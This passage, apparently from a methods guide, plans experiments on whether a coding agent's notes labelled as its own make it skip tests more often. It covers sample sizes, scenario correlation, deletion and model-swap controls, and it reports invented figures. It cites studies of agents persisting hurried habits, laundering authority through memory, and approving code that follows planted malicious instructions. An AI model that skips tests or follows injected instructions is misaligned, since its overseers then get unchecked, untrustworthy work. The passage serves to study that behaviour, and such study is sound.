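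$$n = \frac{(1.960 + 0.842)^2\,[0.24 \times 0.76 + 0.31 \times 0.69]}{(0.31 - 0.24)^2} \approx 635$$

The values 1.960 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for the 5% level and the 80% chance. The same formula gives about 157 runs for the context effect and 105 for the effect of recording the order. Telling 10% from 12% would take more than 3,800 runs, so this experiment can't establish that the neutral note has an effect of its own.

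A small experiment with 100 runs per version would have only about a 20% chance of detecting the authorship effect. The observed difference would have to exceed 12 points to be significant, so a tester who did find an effect would greatly overestimate it.

In practice the runs aren't all independent, because the tester will run each task, or scenario, many times. Some scenarios tempt the agent to skip tests more than others. The *intraclass correlation* is the share of the total variation that comes from such differences between scenarios. If it were 1, the agent would always make the same choice in a given scenario, and all the runs of that scenario would count as a single observation, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains. With 20 runs per scenario, an intraclass correlation of 0.1 and different scenarios for each version, the number of runs per version rises to

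$$635 \times [1 + (20 - 1) \times 0.1] = 635 \times 2.9 \approx 1{,}840$$

That means about 92 scenarios for each version, or 460 in all. Under these assumptions, each version needs at least 64 scenarios, however many times the tester runs each one.

The value of 0.1 is a guess, and a tester should replace it with an estimate from a pilot. Tallam found values between 0.015 and 0.079 in a pilot, but planned the larger study with 0.17 because the pilot's estimate was imprecise. Tallam grouped answers by random seed instead of by scenario, so those figures are only a rough guide. Using 0.17 here would raise the requirement to nearly 2,700 runs per version.

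Using the same scenarios for every version reduces the number. If a scenario tempts the agent to skip tests, it does so under both headings, and much of that temptation cancels out when the tester subtracts one rate from the other. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes the same benefit when two models answer the same questions and tend to find the same ones hard. Let *r* be the correlation between the scenarios' underlying skipping rates under the two headings. The multiplier of 2.9 then becomes approximately

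$$1 - 0.1 + 20 \times 0.1 \times (1 - r)$$

If *r* is 0.8, the multiplier is 1.3 and the tester needs about 825 runs per version. The tester could use the same 42 scenarios for all five versions. If the note's effect varied widely between scenarios, *r* would be lower and the tester would need more runs.

To match the analysis to this design, the tester should calculate the difference between two versions within each scenario, then treat the scenarios as the independent cases. Lin notes that ignoring such groupings can understate the uncertainty by a factor of three or more. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, can calculate the required sample size by simulation when two sets of results share difficult items.

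Because runs are inexpensive, a tester can keep trying new wordings until one produces an effect. Lin recommends registering a few main comparisons in advance and correcting for testing several at once, for example with Holm's method. It applies the strictest threshold to the strongest result and relaxes it for the weaker ones. In the invented results, the authorship effect is the weakest, so the ordinary 5% threshold would apply to it as long as the other two effects passed theirs.

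### Deleting the note, restoring the file and changing the model

If the tester deletes the note straight after the experiment and runs the tasks again, the agent will go back to skipping tests about 10% of the time, because its input is the same as it was without the note.

Deletion is informative only if the note has had time to affect something else. The tester can give one group of agents their own note and another group the neutral note, let both do ten ordinary working sessions, and allow them to write further notes and change the code. The agents then do the test tasks three times, with different files in place. These numbers are invented too:

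| Files in place during the test tasks | Tests skipped after starting with own note | Tests skipped after starting with neutral note |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 33% | 13% |
| Everything except the starting note | 21% | 13% |
| Only the files from before the experiment | 10% | 10% |

The difference between the groups is 20 points while the starting notes are in place, and 8 points after the tester deletes them. The share that remains is

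$$\frac{21 - 13}{33 - 13} = 0.40$$

The group with the neutral note is essential, because ten sessions of work might change how often any agent tests. Tallam's first experiment had no such group. To find the source of the remaining 8 points, the tester could restore the code and keep the later notes, or restore the notes and keep the later code. If the agents don't return to 10% after every file is restored, something outside the files has changed. The provider may have updated the model, or a memory feature may have stored information elsewhere.

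A test after ten sessions can also reveal effects that build up. In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026), researchers wrote an agent's own action log back into its history. Doing this once had no effect, but after three rounds the agent's rate of legitimate actions was 14.3 percentage points below that of a control whose history received the same number of neutral updates.

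Restoring an identity file needs a slightly different test, because the agent may rewrite the file. Suppose the agent copies its preference for speed from its notes into SOUL.md. The tester restores the old SOUL.md, keeps the notes, and measures the agent's choices immediately and again after ten more working sessions. If skipping drops at first and then rises, and the preference reappears in the file, the agent has probably rebuilt it from the notes. If the old file is much shorter than the one it replaces, the tester should pad it with irrelevant text to the same length, as Tallam's planned study does in one of its conditions.

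To see whether the effect persists after a change of model, the tester gives the same files to a new model. The new model needs its own runs with the neutral note. If it skips tests 26% of the time with the note about speed and 24% with the neutral note, the note about speed adds only 2 points, even though 26% is close to the original 31%. The words "written by you" in the heading are also ambiguous when the previous model wrote the note, so the tester could compare them with "written by the model you replaced".

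Moving the files could itself disturb the agent, so the tester should also move them to a new installation of the old model. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* includes a similar control. After a simulated world was exported and reloaded unchanged, one agent took no actions on its social platform. When the world was reloaded with that agent's memories and conversation history replaced by another agent's, it took four actions and interacted with six others. The unchanged copy makes it less likely that reloading the world caused the activity, although each version was run only once.

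A result that holds in two or three models is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about models in general. Lin advises treating comparisons among fewer than five models as essentially descriptive.

### How the result can mislead

Several problems leave signs in the data:

| Sign in the data | Likely problem | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's messages mention a deadline or an impatient user | It assumes that the old hurry still applies | State more clearly that the user and project are new |
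| The two headings give similar results, and the agent can't name the author | It didn't notice or believe the heading | Make the heading clearer and repeat the runs before concluding that authorship has no effect |
| With the neutral note, skipping depends on which author the heading names | The heading affects the agent whatever the note contains | Subtract the difference between the two neutral groups from the authorship effect |
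| The authorship effect appears only when the prompt encourages consistency | The agent is complying with the prompt | Report both prompts and don't attribute the effect to authorship |
| The effect is strong in tasks that resemble a published experiment and weak in new ones | The model is recalling the result | Use only new tasks in the main analysis |
| The agent says it values speed but tests as often as before | The note changed only its self-description | Report the two measures separately |
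| The same version gives different results in the first and last week | The provider may have changed the model | Run all versions in mixed order, record the model's exact version and repeat the affected runs |

Small changes in wording can matter a great deal. Lin cites a test of whether models understand that people can hold false beliefs. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 0% in a variant where an object was on a box instead of in it. A tester should write several versions of the note about speed and use each with both headings. If the authorship effect appears with only one version, that version's wording is probably the cause.

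The way the note reaches the agent can matter as much as its wording. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026), which reports three studies of Claude Opus 5, describes an agent that guesses which plan a customer has and saves the guess. When the agent retrieves the guess from its memory store days later, a record number and timestamp make it look like a fact that somebody checked. If one version of the coding agent's note arrived this way and another arrived as plain text, the tester couldn't separate the effect of the author from that of the format. Using the same format for both versions solves that problem, but the result may then hold only for that format.

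An experiment that relies on labels could also miss a real authorship effect. Khullar and colleagues found that models judge text in their own earlier turn more leniently than text merely labelled as theirs. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve code in which they had followed a planted malicious instruction when that code appeared in their own earlier turn. This leniency was often weaker or absent when another model had written the code. A note that the tester wrote and labelled as the agent's own may therefore influence the agent less than a note the agent wrote.

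Notes and histories written by a tester can also contain habits that the agent wouldn't have recorded. In *Experience Rot* (2026), agents did tasks for which their earlier experience was out of date. They succeeded 46% of the time after doing the earlier task themselves, but 88% of the time when the researchers had written the history. The researchers' history included a step that checked the stored result, and the agents copied that step. Without it, the success rate fell to 58%.

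The tester can address both problems by repeating the experiment with real notes. Agents would work under an order to hurry and then write their own notes, which the software would give to new sessions under each heading. Only some of the notes will mention the order, and those may differ from the rest in other ways too. The tester should therefore add or remove the sentence about the order at random, leaving everything else as the agent wrote it, rather than simply compare the two groups.

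Other researchers will need enough detail to repeat the experiment. In *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues list 14 items that a large panel of experts agreed on, including the exact model version, the date of access, the full prompts, the number of runs and whether the sessions had persistent memory. For the memory item, the report on this experiment should list every file the agent could read and confirm that no other memory feature was switched on.
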